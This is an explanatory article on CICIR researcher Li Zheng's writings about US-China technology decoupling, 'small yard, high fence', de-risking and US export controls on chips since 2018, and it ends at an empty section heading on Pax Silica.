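# Li Zheng on China-US technology competition, "small yard, high fence" and decoupling

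## Who is Li Zheng, and what do the disputed terms mean?

Li Zheng (李峥) studies US technology policy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state research institute in Beijing. Since 2020 Li has written about why the US government began to cut technological links with China, whether it can succeed, and how China should respond. From 2018 the US government restricted what Chinese firms could buy from American suppliers, first in telecommunications and later in advanced chips. Li's work is part of the continuing debate among scholars and officials in both countries about the purpose of these restrictions and how far they should extend.

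The terms "decoupling", "small yard, high fence" and "de-risking" are central to much of the argument. Chinese scholars routinely describe US policy as "decoupling", while US officials deny that the term fits.

### Career and writings

Li Zheng signed *Biden Wants To Change Tracks in US-China Technology Competition* as an associate researcher (副研究员) at CICIR's Institute of American Studies. Huanqiu, the Chinese-language outlet of the Global Times (环球时报), published the article on 30 July 2021. Watching America, a website that translates foreign commentary about the United States, carries the Chinese text with an English version. Li Zheng had reportedly become the institute's deputy director by February 2026.

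China-US Focus, an English-language opinion site published by a Hong Kong foundation, gives Li Zheng a different title. Li's author page there still listed "Assistant Research Processor" above an article from March 2026. This is probably a mistranslation of 助理研究员 (assistant researcher), a rank below the one Li already held in 2021, so the site is unreliable on Li's seniority.

It better shows the range of subjects Li Zheng covers. Between October 2020 and June 2022 Li Zheng wrote there on vaccines, ageing populations, green energy, food security and the US midterm elections, and only occasionally on technology or scientific talent. From April 2023 Li Zheng wrote more often about artificial intelligence, scientific exchange and Donald Trump's policies. Technology is the main subject of roughly a third of the twenty commentaries from those years. An earlier one, *Tech Prospects 10 Years Out*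 (2020), opens with the China-US Innovation Dialogue, which the two governments set up in 2010 to promote cooperation and limit the risks of competition. Li Zheng judged the dialogue far-sighted but unsuccessful, and expected 2020 to be another critical point.

Li Zheng's scholarly writing is harder to access. One journal article can be identified with confidence, though there may be others. It examines the motives and long-term trends behind US-driven technological decoupling (美国推动中美科技“脱钩”的深层动因及长期趋势) and appeared in the first issue of 现代国际关系 (Contemporary International Relations) for 2020. English-language readers rely largely for its content on *Mind the Gap* (Hoyle, 2021), a survey of Chinese academic views on decoupling for a research centre in New Zealand. Hoyle quotes a few phrases and summarises a point or two, which shows a line of argument but not the evidence behind it. The July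 2021 newspaper piece is open to anyone in full in both languages, so readers can check the translation against the original.

### A second Li Zheng

The CICIR researcher Li Zheng (李峥) has the same romanised name as Li Zheng (李征), who was a doctoral student in economics at Jilin University in Changchun in 2020. That year, Wang Da and Li Zheng (李征) discussed US decoupling from China during the pandemic in *全球疫情冲击背景下美国对华“脱钩”战略与应对*, published in the journal Northeast Asia Forum (东北亚论坛).

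The mistake is easy to make because the two wrote on the same subject in the same year, and both stressed China's progress in 5G mobile networks. Hoyle cites them in consecutive sentences, one as "Wang and Li" and the other in a footnote. Hoyle's text also has several other scholars called Li. The claim that the United States wants to turn China into its "vassal" comes from Li Shenming, and the warning that Washington might revive an economic containment strategy from fifty years ago comes from Li Wei, so neither should be attributed to Li Zheng.

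### CICIR and its authors

CICIR publishes 现代国际关系 and a separate English-language journal, also called Contemporary International Relations. Western scholars and journalists widely report that the institute has ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and security agency.

Because of this tie, CICIR's analysts probably write partly for officials and are unlikely to publish an attack on a settled policy of the Chinese leadership. The tie is not evidence that Li Zheng does intelligence work, or that any particular article states a government position. Hoyle similarly says that articles in all the mainland journals in the survey fall within the "permission space" of Chinese academia but may well represent what their authors believe.

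Hoyle's findings also suggest where that space is narrow. Chinese scholars agreed strongly that the United States had started the decoupling to contain China, and few of them engaged seriously with American concerns. They disagreed a good deal about whether decoupling was really happening and how far it would go. So when Li Zheng blames Washington, it does little to distinguish Li from other Chinese scholars. Li's forecasts and explanations of US motives are more informative, because a Chinese author had room to say something else about those subjects.

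### Decoupling and selective decoupling

Decoupling (脱钩) now means deliberately cutting links between two economies, here in technology, data, capital, markets and talent. In Chinese economics the word once had nearly the opposite connotation. According to Hoyle, before the financial crisis of 2008–2009 Chinese writers associated it with "decoupling theory", which held that emerging economies were becoming able to withstand foreign shocks and grow without depending on rich countries. In that sense, decoupling from the United States was good for China. After the crisis, writers worried that the American recovery was doing little for Chinese growth because Washington was deliberately weakening the economic relationship.

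The political sense of "decoupling" spread during Trump's first presidency. In 2018 Wang You and Chen Dingding argued in 现代国际关系 that decoupling between states was political and strategic as well as economic. They described it as a condition in which two countries depend less on each other and are less willing to cooperate. Wang and Li note that the Financial Times made the term one of its words of the year for 2019. In May 2020 Trump spoke publicly of cutting off the whole relationship with China.

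"Decoupling" is still ambiguous because it can mean a policy or the result of a policy, and it can be total or partial. In an April 2022 report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Jon Bateman described a partial decoupling of the two countries' technology systems as already under way. Some of the Chinese scholars in Hoyle's survey thought full decoupling almost impossible, given decades of shared economic interests. These positions are compatible, so anyone who predicts that decoupling will fail, as Li Zheng does, needs to specify which kind they mean and how they would measure failure.

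Selective decoupling is deliberate partial decoupling, in which a government cuts links in certain technologies and leaves the rest in place. In the July 2021 article, Li Zheng traces the phrase to *Meeting the China Challenge*, an American report of November 2020 that also recommended "small yard, high fence". The Chinese version of the article attributes the report to a technology group under the US Congress's "China Task Force", while the English version names the Working Group on Science and Technology in U.S.-China Relations. The English attribution fits better, because Li Zheng introduces the report in both versions as coming from outside government. Readers of the Chinese version could mistake a think-tank proposal for the view of Congress.

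### "Small yard, high fence"

"Small yard, high fence" is a policy in which the government picks a short list of critical technologies (the yard), places very strict controls on them (the fence), and leaves everything else open to normal exchange. The Chinese term, 小院高墙, literally means "small courtyard, high wall", so some translations back into English say "wall" instead of the original American "fence".

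The fullest Chinese account of where "small yard, high fence" came from is *The Biden Administration's Scientific and Technological Competition Strategy toward China* (2022), by Shen Yi and Mo Fei of Fudan University in Shanghai, which appeared in CICIR's English journal. Shen and Mo trace the idea to a space defence strategy under Robert Gates, who was secretary of defence under Barack Obama. They then describe how Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, researchers at the think tank New America, applied it to technological competition with China in October 2018. The evidence for Gates's role is weaker than the evidence for theirs, because Shen and Mo cite a web article rather than a speech or document by Gates. On their reading, the fence would protect what was inside and, by marking a clear boundary, limit the damage that restrictions did to the rest of the relationship.

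Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, made the phrase official language in a series of speeches in the autumn of 2022. By then, Li Zheng had been writing about it as a guide to Biden's policy for more than a year. *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, by Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society and a business consultant who is critical of the controls, describes how Sullivan combined the promise of a small yard with two other commitments. The United States would seek as large a lead as possible over China in key technologies, rather than stay a set distance ahead, as earlier policy had aimed to do. It would also count computing, biotechnology and green technology among the fields that mattered to national security. Triolo finds these commitments hard to reconcile with a small yard because together they cover whole supply chains, from semiconductors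 to batteries and wind turbines. Defenders of the controls reply that advanced computing could shape future military balances, and that limiting access to it is prudent even at a clear economic cost.

A related term, choke point (卡脖子, literally "gripping the neck"), means a component or tool that one side cannot replace and the other can withhold. China and the United States both use the term. Xi Jinping told Chinese scientists in May 2018 to concentrate on such vulnerable places, and Li Zheng lists choke points among the four dimensions of technological competition that *Asymmetric Competition*, an American strategy report of January 2021, sets out.

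### De-risking

De-risking (去风险) came from finance, where it means reducing the likelihood or size of a loss. *试析美欧日对华“去风险”政策* (2023), a study of US, European and Japanese policy by Chang Sichun and Li Qingru of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, dates the term's move into diplomacy to spring 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used it in a speech on 30 March, saying that Europe wanted to reduce its risks from China but not to decouple. Sullivan used it on 27 April, in a speech that also kept "small yard, high fence" for core technologies. In May the G7 leaders included the idea in their joint statement at Hiroshima.

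Chang and Li think "de-risking" is mostly a new word for an existing policy, at least in the United States. They see little difference between American de-risking and what they call Biden's earlier "precise decoupling" (精准脱钩), and they argue that the milder term helped Washington win over allies who disliked the harsher one. Their evidence is more mixed for Europe, where governments also wanted to depend less on Russian energy and, in some digital fields, on American companies. No government strictly defined de-risking, which made it easy to agree on.

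### US measures since 2018

Most of the measures in dispute are export controls, which are legal limits on selling specified goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. An important one is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods. The first big cases concerned ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment.

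| Date | US measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | The Commerce Department bars US firms from selling components to ZTE. It lifts the ban after ZTE pays a large fine and reorganises its board. | Wang and Li |
| August 2018 | The department adds 44 Chinese companies to the Entity List. | Wang and Li |
| May 2019 | It adds Huawei and 68 subsidiaries in 26 countries and regions. | Wang and Li |
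| May 2020 | It requires a licence from any company that supplies Huawei with products containing US technology. | Wang and Li |
| October 2022 | It imposes broad controls on advanced computing chips and the equipment for making chips. | Triolo |
| August 2023 | Biden orders limits on US investment in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies. | Chang and Li |
| October 2023 and December 2024 | The Commerce Department widens the chip and equipment controls. | Triolo |
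| April 2025 | It tells Nvidia, AMD and Intel that they need licences for some chips they could previously sell to China. | Triolo |

The October 2022 rules applied to a level of technology, whoever the Chinese buyer was, whereas the earlier actions against ZTE and Huawei had singled out companies. For processors, the limit was the 16/14-nanometre generation of manufacturing, although Triolo points out that leading manufacturers had already reached 7 and 5 nanometres. Nvidia redesigned its products to fall just under the limits for AI chips, US officials tightened those limits in 2023, and Nvidia redesigned again to produce the H20. That chip proved well suited to running trained AI models, and the US government restricted it too in April 2025.

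Chang and Li report that, under American pressure, Japan restricted 23 types of chip-making equipment from July 2023, and the Netherlands introduced new limits that September on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. China responded by requiring export licences from April 2025 for seven rare earth elements and magnets made from them. It widened the scheme in October, then suspended the expansion.

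By early 2026 US policy was mixed. The government had suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed firms. It was also prepared to allow sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, but because of the conditions it set, it had approved no exports by late February, according to Triolo. At the same time, it was recruiting partners for new supply-chain arrangements such as Pax Silica. After investigating China's semiconductor industry, the US trade office announced additional duties on Chinese chips from June 2027 and said it would announce the rates at least a month beforehand. Liang and Hu (2026) condemned the decision in *U.S. Probe on China's Chips Exposes Double Standard*, a comment in a Chinese newspaper.

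The suspension and the H200 conditions could both be revised, so the position of February 2026 may not have lasted to the end of the year. In *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹*, published in mid-2026, Wang Honggang and Jiang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued that Trump's second-term strategy continued and upgraded his first-term strategy and Biden's. They expected a long stalemate between the two countries, which could end in steadier relations or in confrontation.

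## Why does Li Zheng expect decoupling to fail?

Li Zheng published two pieces on technological decoupling at the start of 2020, after Washington had put Huawei on the Entity List but well before it restricted advanced chip exports to China as a whole. In the 现代国际关系 article, he explains why the US government turned to decoupling and disputes the premise of the policy. In *Tech Prospects 10 Years Out*, an essay for China-US Focus, he considers whether separate technology systems could survive in the world market. He argues in the article that decoupling would significantly harm the United States and leaves the outcome open in the essay, so neither text quite predicts failure.

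Hoyle, the main source on the article, spreads Li's points across sections on the balance of power, political systems and globalisation. Hoyle often credits them to "scholars" in general, naming Li only in the footnotes. The individual claims are therefore fairly secure, but any account of how Li connected them is partly guesswork.

### Why Washington turned to decoupling

Li had offered a simpler explanation earlier. Segal (2019), a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Li in *Seizing Core Technologies* as saying that the United States views technology as the "last barrier" for constraining China's challenge. Li added that US actions had "risen to the strategic level" and aimed to curb the rise of China's technology industry as a whole. Segal presents these remarks as typical of a consensus in Beijing that Washington wanted to contain China. The paper first appeared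 in the China Leadership Monitor, an American journal on Chinese politics, on 1 June 2019, but the footnote nearest the quotation cites a Chinese news item of 6 August 2018, so Li probably made the remarks within four months of the ZTE ban.

The 2020 article gives more reasons for Washington's alarm, including China's lead in 5G technology and applications, which Li describes as a "small-scale" Sputnik shock. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and the US government responded by founding NASA and spending heavily on science education. China's 5G lead made Americans ask whether their innovation system and science diplomacy suited an era of great-power competition. Li thought it might also split the international standards for underlying technologies, the shared specifications that allow one company's phone to work on another company's network.

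According to Li, US officials also worried that Beijing would use public money to close the gap in disruptive technologies such as 5G and artificial intelligence, while Washington could not make private American investors fund research with uncertain returns. The worry is understandable. Segal reports that Beijing had mobilised between $100 billion and $150 billion in public and private funds over several years to build a domestic chip industry. But the worry only partly explains decoupling, because a government that has it could instead spend more on its own research.

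Li's point about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, better explains why Washington chose restrictions. After the Cold War, the centre of American innovation moved from the military to private companies. Unlike military programmes, which can keep their results secret, companies want to sell theirs. China could therefore obtain advanced dual-use technology legally, and the US government made resetting its export controls a priority.

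The last cause is Donald Trump's "America First" politics. Li argues that it turned non-political questions into political and populist ones, and that it was the main source of legitimacy for the Trump administration's unilateral actions. This explanation has held up less well than the others. Bateman (2022), in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, finds that the new American attitude took shape in Barack Obama's second term, before Trump put it into practice, and that Joe Biden largely embraced it. If so, "America First" may explain the style and speed of the early measures, but the policy did not depend on it, because the dual-use problem remained whoever was president.

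### How seriously does Li take American concerns?

Hoyle finds that Chinese scholars seldom examined China's own actions critically and that few engaged seriously with American concerns. Hoyle is judging the literature as a whole and does not single out Li.

It applies to Li's article only in part. Li identifies a real American concern about dual-use technology and explains how it arose, without treating it as a pretext, and also gives a reasoned explanation of the fear of state investment. But in Hoyle's summary, Li says that China obtained the technology legally, and Hoyle mentions no discussion of illegal means. American officials were making serious allegations about those at the time. In January 2019 the US Justice Department unsealed indictments alleging that Huawei had stolen technology from T-Mobile, a mobile phone company, and had a formal policy of paying bonuses to employees who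 stole confidential information from competitors. Segal also writes that Chinese commercial hacking declined briefly after a 2015 agreement between Xi Jinping and Obama, then returned. Li's eight-page article may contain more than Hoyle reports.

The criticism fits Li's newspaper-style commentary better. In *Keeping One’s Head in the Tech Arena*, published in October 2020, Li says that security was not Washington's priority in the proposed deal over TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and that Washington wanted a psychological advantage over China or even an election issue. Li offers no evidence for this and does not consider what an app's owner might do with access to Americans' data.

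Other Chinese commentators went further. Hao Min (2022), in *如何看这波“中美科技脱钩”说*, discusses Bateman's report and concludes that the wish to preserve American technological hegemony far outweighs any real security need. Yet five of the report's nine policy objectives concern national security, including limiting espionage and preventing sabotage in a crisis. Bateman treats each objective separately and asks which technologies justify restrictions. Li's journal article is closer to this kind of analysis than Hao's commentary, although Li explains American fears without assessing whether they are justified.

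### The "idealized assumption"

Li's main objection is that decoupling rests on an "idealized assumption" (理想化假设) that it will weaken China's national innovation system and benefit the American one. Li argues that the American system's main advantage is its openness to a wide variety of technology, skilled workers and capital. Cutting links with China would reduce all of these, so the United States would damage the source of its own lead.

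American companies and universities had reasons to resist decoupling, and a later essay by Li cites their resistance as a reason it would be hard to achieve in the short term. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, writes in the foreword to Bateman's report that China's technology sector provides skilled labour and revenue that help sustain American research, but he supports some separation. Bateman also warns that restrictions can harm American innovators, discourage more activity than officials intended, or fail to stop the threat at all.

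The other half of the assumption is that decoupling would weaken China. Hoyle reports that several scholars expected decoupling to make China more self-reliant, but does not cite Li's article for this. Li makes the point in the October 2020 essay, writing that American pressure reinforces China's determination to support independent innovation. *Chinese Science Policy at a Crossroads*, an essay in the American magazine Issues in Science and Technology, also warns that US efforts to decouple could leave China more independent and more capable.

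The evidence from patent data for this expectation is mixed. In *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance*, Han, Jiang and Mei (2020) measured how far the two countries' technologies had separated and how much each country relied on the other's. They found that integration rose steadily over the first two decades of the century, while China's dependence on the United States grew in the first decade and shrank in the second. Within a given field, however, decoupling predicted growing Chinese dependence on American technology, and this dependence predicted less decoupling later.

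That pattern partly supports Li, because it suggests that separation tends to reverse itself, but it does not support the idea that separation quickly makes China independent. It also comes largely from years when Chinese firms could still turn to American technology if they fell behind. Export controls are meant to remove that option, so separation may not reverse under them.

China's dependence on people trained in America may be smaller than supporters of decoupling assume. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, a study of almost 14 million domestic Chinese patent publications, finds that fewer than one in ten patents in critical technologies involve an inventor with US experience. It also finds that patents are not concentrated in large companies such as Huawei, and that universities have contributed much more than state-owned enterprises. If patents are a fair guide, blocking a few famous companies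 or restricting scientific exchange would not affect most Chinese inventors.

Washington may continue decoupling even if Li is right about the damage to the United States. A government may accept a loss if it expects its rival to lose more, or if it thinks the security gain outweighs the loss. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a paper from an American think tank that favours military restraint, describes scientific nationalism replacing an earlier openness in both countries. According to the paper, the belief that scientific exchange threatens national security has increasingly overshadowed cooperation. Officials who hold that belief will probably see less openness as partly a benefit. Li's argument is strong against the claim that decoupling does the United States no harm, but weaker as a forecast of what Washington will do.

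### The argument from markets

The January 2020 essay approaches the question from the side of the buyer. Li begins with the fear that the two countries' technology industries will separate within ten years and adopt incompatible standards, products and services. Li thinks this may be too pessimistic, and warns that people often exaggerate both the speed of technological progress and the difficulty of solving the security problems it creates. The argument then runs as follows:

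1. Computing keeps getting cheaper. Li expects its unit cost to fall below 7% of the 2020 level by 2030, which means halving about every two and a half years.
2. Cheaper services and devices spread to less developed countries, until use there approaches the level in rich countries. This growing demand leads companies to concentrate on development and low costs, and to give politics and security a lower priority.
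3. Only a few platforms and standards can win in international competition. Every company would like to have its own system and collect the profits, so in this sense attempts at decoupling are normal in technology markets. Most of them fail.
4. A new system has to prove that it is technically and functionally better. Otherwise it will struggle against existing systems, which have lower development costs. Countries or companies that choose to decouple and fail will suffer huge losses.

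Li's example for the third step is Microsoft, which launched a mobile phone operating system in 2010 to compete with Apple and Google. By Li's account, the attempt failed within four years.

Li also describes a trend in the other direction. Governments, including those of developing countries, were growing more worried about the security of information technology and had begun to restrict some of its uses. Li expected this to continue throughout the 2020s. Li does not say whether cheap products or security fears would matter more, which is one reason the essay contains no firm forecast.

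Li concludes that it is impossible to tell whether complete decoupling will have happened by 2030, so quoting the essay as a prediction that decoupling must fail would misrepresent it. Companies might find technical solutions to the security concerns, or decoupling might stay limited. Public concern might also redirect research and prevent the worst outcomes. Li recommends international governance of technology to avoid the cost of decoupling.

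### What governments can do that Microsoft could not

Microsoft's failure to sell its phones is weak evidence about what two large states can achieve. Microsoft had to persuade customers in an open market, whereas a government can ban the competing product, subsidise a replacement and order its own agencies to buy it.

In August 2020, for example, the U.S. Commerce Department announced new restrictions aimed at cutting Huawei's access to commercially available chips (Hunter and Wu, 2020, *U.S. puts new curbs on access by China’s Huawei to U.S. technology*). Microsoft had no comparable way to stop Apple or Google from buying parts.

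Such restrictions also make it easier for the new system to find users. Segal reported in 2019 that Huawei had built its own operating systems for phones and laptops in case US sanctions cut it off from Google's and Microsoft's software. If Washington withholds the established product, a Chinese replacement that is good enough can find users in China even if it isn't better. Li's fourth step, however, assumes that buyers can still choose the older system.

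The same difficulty appears at the beginning of Li's own essay, where Li says that the two governments expected too much of the Innovation Dialogue because they overestimated the role of business factors in technology. Companies wanted to cooperate, but the security concerns of US military and intelligence agencies prevailed. If that happened in the 2010s, Li needs a reason to expect commercial interests to do better in the 2020s. Li suggests that technical solutions might reduce the security concerns, but gives no example of one that had satisfied the agencies.

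By October 2020 Li was giving state power much more weight. *Keeping One's Head in the Tech Arena* discusses the Clean Network, a State Department plan from that August to exclude Chinese companies from American telecommunications carriers, app stores, apps, cloud services and undersea cables. Li calls the plan impractical and says it lacks a legal basis, but takes it as a sign that Washington might try to cut digital ties quickly, regardless of the commercial or policy harm. The essay describes the treatment of Huawei as "digital decapitation", in which the US government uses American monopolies in certain technologies to cut off a company's essential supplies and finance.

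Bateman's findings suggest that Li underestimated Washington's legal powers. US law lets officials restrict the movement of technology between the two countries on broad grounds such as "national security" or "the public interest". According to Bateman, officials had used most of these powers to only a small fraction of their potential. Parts of the Clean Network may still have been unlawful, but a general shortage of legal authority was unlikely to stop decoupling.

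Li's October essay relies instead on retaliation. Countries without America's technological strength could still restrict US technology companies' access to their markets, finance or data. If enough of them did so, Li argues, American technological dominance would shrink along with globalisation. This is a better argument than the Microsoft example because it concerns what governments can do to one another. But it depends on other governments being willing to accept the consequences of a dispute with Washington.

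The market argument still holds to some extent outside China and the United States, where neither government can order people to buy its products. Segal notes that Bahrain, Iceland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed deals for Huawei's 5G equipment despite American warnings. Most of these countries are rich, so the deals provide little evidence about demand for cheap products in poorer ones, but they do suggest that a US campaign against a Chinese supplier can fail to convince foreign buyers.

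### Is decoupling already under way?

Fang Xingdong, a professor at Zhejiang University, told Chinese readers in June 2022 to stop hoping the policy would go away. *丢掉幻想，直面美国“科技脱钩”* ("Drop illusions and face US 'technological decoupling'") (Fang, 2022) argues that American policymakers had reached a consensus and were already putting it into law. For thirty years most Chinese technology companies had grown by building on American core technology, and Fang thinks they cannot return to that arrangement.

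Fang and Li disagree most clearly about how much decoupling would hurt the United States. Li argues that it would seriously damage American innovation. Fang says the effect on the US technology industry would be relatively limited because the country has its own complete innovation system, and calls the contest asymmetric. Fang expects Washington to stop only if China masters core technologies, if Chinese companies can beat American ones in world markets, or if decoupling comes to hurt the United States more than it hurts China. Fang thus treats heavy American losses as a future possibility, while Li treats them as a likely result of the policy itself. Neither gives figures that would settle the question.

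Fang writes that the effectiveness of "small yard, high fence" was still unknown, and urges China to remain open because the United States and Europe together have only a fifth of the world's internet users. This is close to Li's view of the importance of other markets. Unlike Li, Fang thinks China should prepare for a long separation from American technology whether or not Washington eventually regrets it.

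Bateman's conclusion that partial decoupling was "well underway" in April 2022 is also hard to reconcile with a simple forecast of failure. The US government had been a primary driver of it, although Beijing and other governments had also played an active part. Chinese investment in American technology companies had already fallen sharply before Li wrote in 2020. According to Segal, it dropped from $18.7 billion in 2016 to $2.2 billion in 2018, as US officials examined such deals more closely.

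Bateman shares Li's concern about costs but thinks they might not prevent decoupling, because no single government would control the process. Modest restrictions by Washington could set off a cycle in which companies and foreign governments cut links early to protect themselves. The resulting decoupling might be broader and faster than anyone in Washington had planned.

Li's arguments are most persuasive against complete decoupling, in which each country would have to build and sell its own entire technology system. Bateman recommends more limited restrictions that delay Chinese breakthroughs in a few fields while the United States invests in its own strength. Such a policy could succeed even if China eventually caught up, as long as the delay was long enough to be useful. The Microsoft example doesn't apply to this kind of policy, and the damage to American openness would be smaller.

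Liu Jin makes a more cautious claim in *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点* (2024), which appeared four years after Li wrote in the same journal. Liu argues that Biden's technology strategy cannot fully achieve its goals because American resources fall short of the strategy's ambitions and its costs are increasingly out of proportion to its benefits. Few government strategies fully achieve their goals, so this forecast is much safer, and less informative, than a prediction that decoupling will fail.

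## How does Li Zheng read "small yard, high fence" and US technology alliances?

Li Zheng's 2020 writings are mostly about a general break between the two countries' technology systems. After Joe Biden took office, Li described the more limited strategy that replaced it in three commentaries for Huanqiu, published in July 2021, May 2022 and February 2026. All three are short newspaper pieces without footnotes, so their account of Washington's intentions is mostly Li's own interpretation of American reports, bills and policies.

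### 2021: restrictions combined with investment

In the July 2021 article, Li argues that Biden and Trump saw the same threat from China but judged American capabilities differently. Biden kept Trump's restrictions on Chinese technology companies. But according to Li, his administration did not believe that decoupling would bring factories and skilled workers back to the United States or slow China's progress, and wanted instead to widen the gap with China by speeding up American innovation.

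Li is harsher about American motives in the 2021 article than in the 2020 journal article, which explained how the concern about dual-use technology arose. The later article describes both human rights and dual use as pretexts (借口) for suppressing Chinese companies, but the English translation applies "pretext" only to human rights.

Li traces the new approach to two American reports. One, *Meeting the China Challenge*, recommended "small yard, high fence", selective decoupling and much higher spending on science. Li notes the report's conclusion that American policy mistakes, rather than China's behaviour, had weakened US technological strength.

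The Chinese text wrongly attributes this report to a congressional group. Yin Nannan and Liu Guozhu (2021), of Zhejiang University, discuss the same report in *塑造大国竞争的工具* ("A tool for shaping great-power competition"). Their footnote credits the Working Group on Science and Technology in U.S.-China Relations, and they name Susan Shirk, a professor at the University of California San Diego, as the report's lead author. Elsewhere in the article, however, they make the same mistake as Li and attribute the report to a congressional group.

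The second report, *Asymmetric Competition*, came from the China Strategy Group, which Eric Schmidt led. Li lists its four dimensions of competition without defining them. Yin and Liu explain them as tests for choosing which technologies belong inside the "small yard":

| Dimension | Question about a technology |
|---|---|
| Choke point | Would its failure cause a larger part of the economy to fail? |
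| Zero-sum competition (Yin and Liu: "competitive moats") | Would leading in it give the United States a strong defensive advantage? |
| Security risk | Could it directly threaten US national security in particular circumstances? |
| Accelerator | Would it speed up American innovation as a whole? |

The accelerator is central to Li's argument. Li's example is semiconductors, which speed up progress in defence, communications and artificial intelligence. A government that thinks this way has a reason to invest in chips at home as well as to keep them from a rival. Li complains that other commentators noticed the reports' support for decoupling but paid less attention to this change in strategy.

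Li cites three spending figures as evidence of the change. The version of the Endless Frontier Act then before Congress would have provided $190 billion over five years for basic research and development at several agencies. Biden's budget requested $10.2 billion for the National Science Foundation, a 20% increase. Support for the semiconductor industry was expected to exceed $50 billion. Li calls the research spending an "exponential" leap, which is an exaggeration. All three figures were still proposals, so they mainly showed what Washington intended.

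### 2022: three lessons from Trump's policy

Li's next commentary, *美国调整科技遏华策略值得关注* ("The US adjustment of its strategy for containing China's technology deserves attention"), appeared on 11 May 2022. It does not use the phrase "small yard, high fence", but it explains why Li thought Biden had moved away from general decoupling. In Li's account, Washington had learned three lessons:

1. The United States could not crush China's technological rise. Trump's measures had not significantly slowed Chinese progress in semiconductors or AI, and they had encouraged more Chinese companies to spend on innovation.
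2. Decoupling was not achievable in the short term. US officials had hoped to create a global innovation chain without China, but they had not found a suitable substitute for it.
3. Washington could not guarantee a fixed technological gap. Export controls might hold China at a certain stage in an existing technology, but China could still catch up or overtake in newer fields such as quantum computing and synthetic biology.

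Li says Biden therefore postponed the decisive moment of the contest and concentrated on strengthening the United States at home. Under this strategy, Washington would continue to restrict key fields, build supply chains that could replace China's, invest in domestic research and industry, and compete for talent. Li's examples of competing for talent include visa extensions for foreign science students and the dropping of some weak cases under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage.

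The supply-chain part had what Li calls a "virtual" side (虚) and a "real" side (实). The virtual side was an alliance based on values such as democracy, human rights and opposition to surveillance. The real side was digital trade negotiations and investment that would help other countries take over production from China.

Li quotes no US official as having drawn these lessons. The first lesson also understates the damage to some Chinese companies. Shen and Mo report that Huawei's share of global smartphone shipments fell from 20% in the second quarter of 2020 to 4% in the first quarter of 2021, after Washington restricted its chip supply. They conclude that US measures raised the cost of Chinese innovation and slowed it, but did not stop China's rise. As evidence, they cite China's move from 17th to 12th place in the Global Innovation Index between 2018 and 2021, but such a broad index is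 weak evidence about advanced chips.

The third lesson is harder to judge. Jake Sullivan rejected the goal of a fixed gap later in 2022, as Li's account would suggest. But Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, and the government was already tightening its controls. In late August, US officials had told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China its A100 and H100, two of its most powerful AI chips, and broader controls followed in October. Li correctly saw that Washington was losing faith in a fixed gap, but underestimated how much it would still rely on restrictions.

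### The American case for narrow controls

Supporters of the strategy say controls should cover only technologies that matter to national security. Yin and Liu cite a 2019 article in which Sullivan called for selective limits on trade and investment in dual-use technology, without ending all technological cooperation with China.

Some early decisions fit this description. In August 2021 the US government let Huawei buy chips for certain car parts, including displays and sensors, although it still restricted the company's access to other chips. Shen and Mo also mention the 352 products that Washington exempted from tariffs in March 2022. The Huawei licences are better evidence, because officials distinguished between uses of chips by the same company. The tariff exemptions included goods that the United States could not produce, so they may show American dependence more than restraint.

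It became harder to argue that the controls are narrow after October 2022. A list of controlled chips can be short, but if most advanced AI depends on those chips, the controls can affect a large part of China's technology industry. Defenders can reasonably answer that the same chips have military uses and that no list could separate military from civilian uses. Li's description of dual use as a pretext doesn't address this problem.

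### 2026: from a "restriction paradigm" to a "competition paradigm"

India joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, on 20 February 2026. The US ambassador to India, Sergio Gor, called it the coalition that would define the century's economic and technological order, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). On 26 February, Huanqiu published Li's third commentary, *美式“硅和平”的明牌与暗棋* ("The open cards and hidden moves of America's Pax Silica"), in a discussion with two other Chinese scholars.

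Li calls "small yard, high fence" a "restriction paradigm" (限制范式) based on export controls, the Entity List and strict enforcement. Pax Silica is closer to what Li calls a "competition paradigm" (竞争范式), in which the United States and its partners build their own supply capacity and use rules, investment and joint projects to change where companies produce technology. Li thinks the long-term aim is to lock other countries into an American-led system. The contest then extends beyond a few critical technologies to minerals, energy, industrial parks and the links between countries.

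Li suggests that three arrangements may fit inside one another:

- The inner layer is Chip 4, a proposed grouping of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It would secure the most sensitive chip manufacturing and the tools it requires.
- Pax Silica is the middle layer. It would give governments a shared political justification and help them coordinate their policies.
- The outer layer is a global version of Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025. It would turn the strategy into physical projects, including AI industrial parks.

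Export controls remain the foundation, but Li says Washington now treats them as "policy blocks" (政策积木), which it can assemble, combine and take apart. This description fits US policy in early 2026, when the government had suspended some controls and made others conditional. Li also expects Pax Silica's members to gradually adopt such controls in their own laws and business practices.

The contrast between the two paradigms is too sharp, judging by Li's earlier work. In 2021 Li presented "small yard, high fence" alongside a large investment programme. In 2022 Li described Biden using trade talks and investment to help partners replace Chinese production, which is much of what the "competition paradigm" involves. By 2026 Li uses the phrase to mean only restriction. This narrower meaning is closer to the original idea of a fence around selected technologies, but it leaves out half of the Biden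 strategy that Li had described.

Shen and Mo's analysis suggests one reason restriction came to define the Biden years. They argued in 2022 that Washington lacked the money to strengthen American industry quickly but had ample power to restrict others through its control of core technologies, finance and consumer markets.

### What Pax Silica's founding text says

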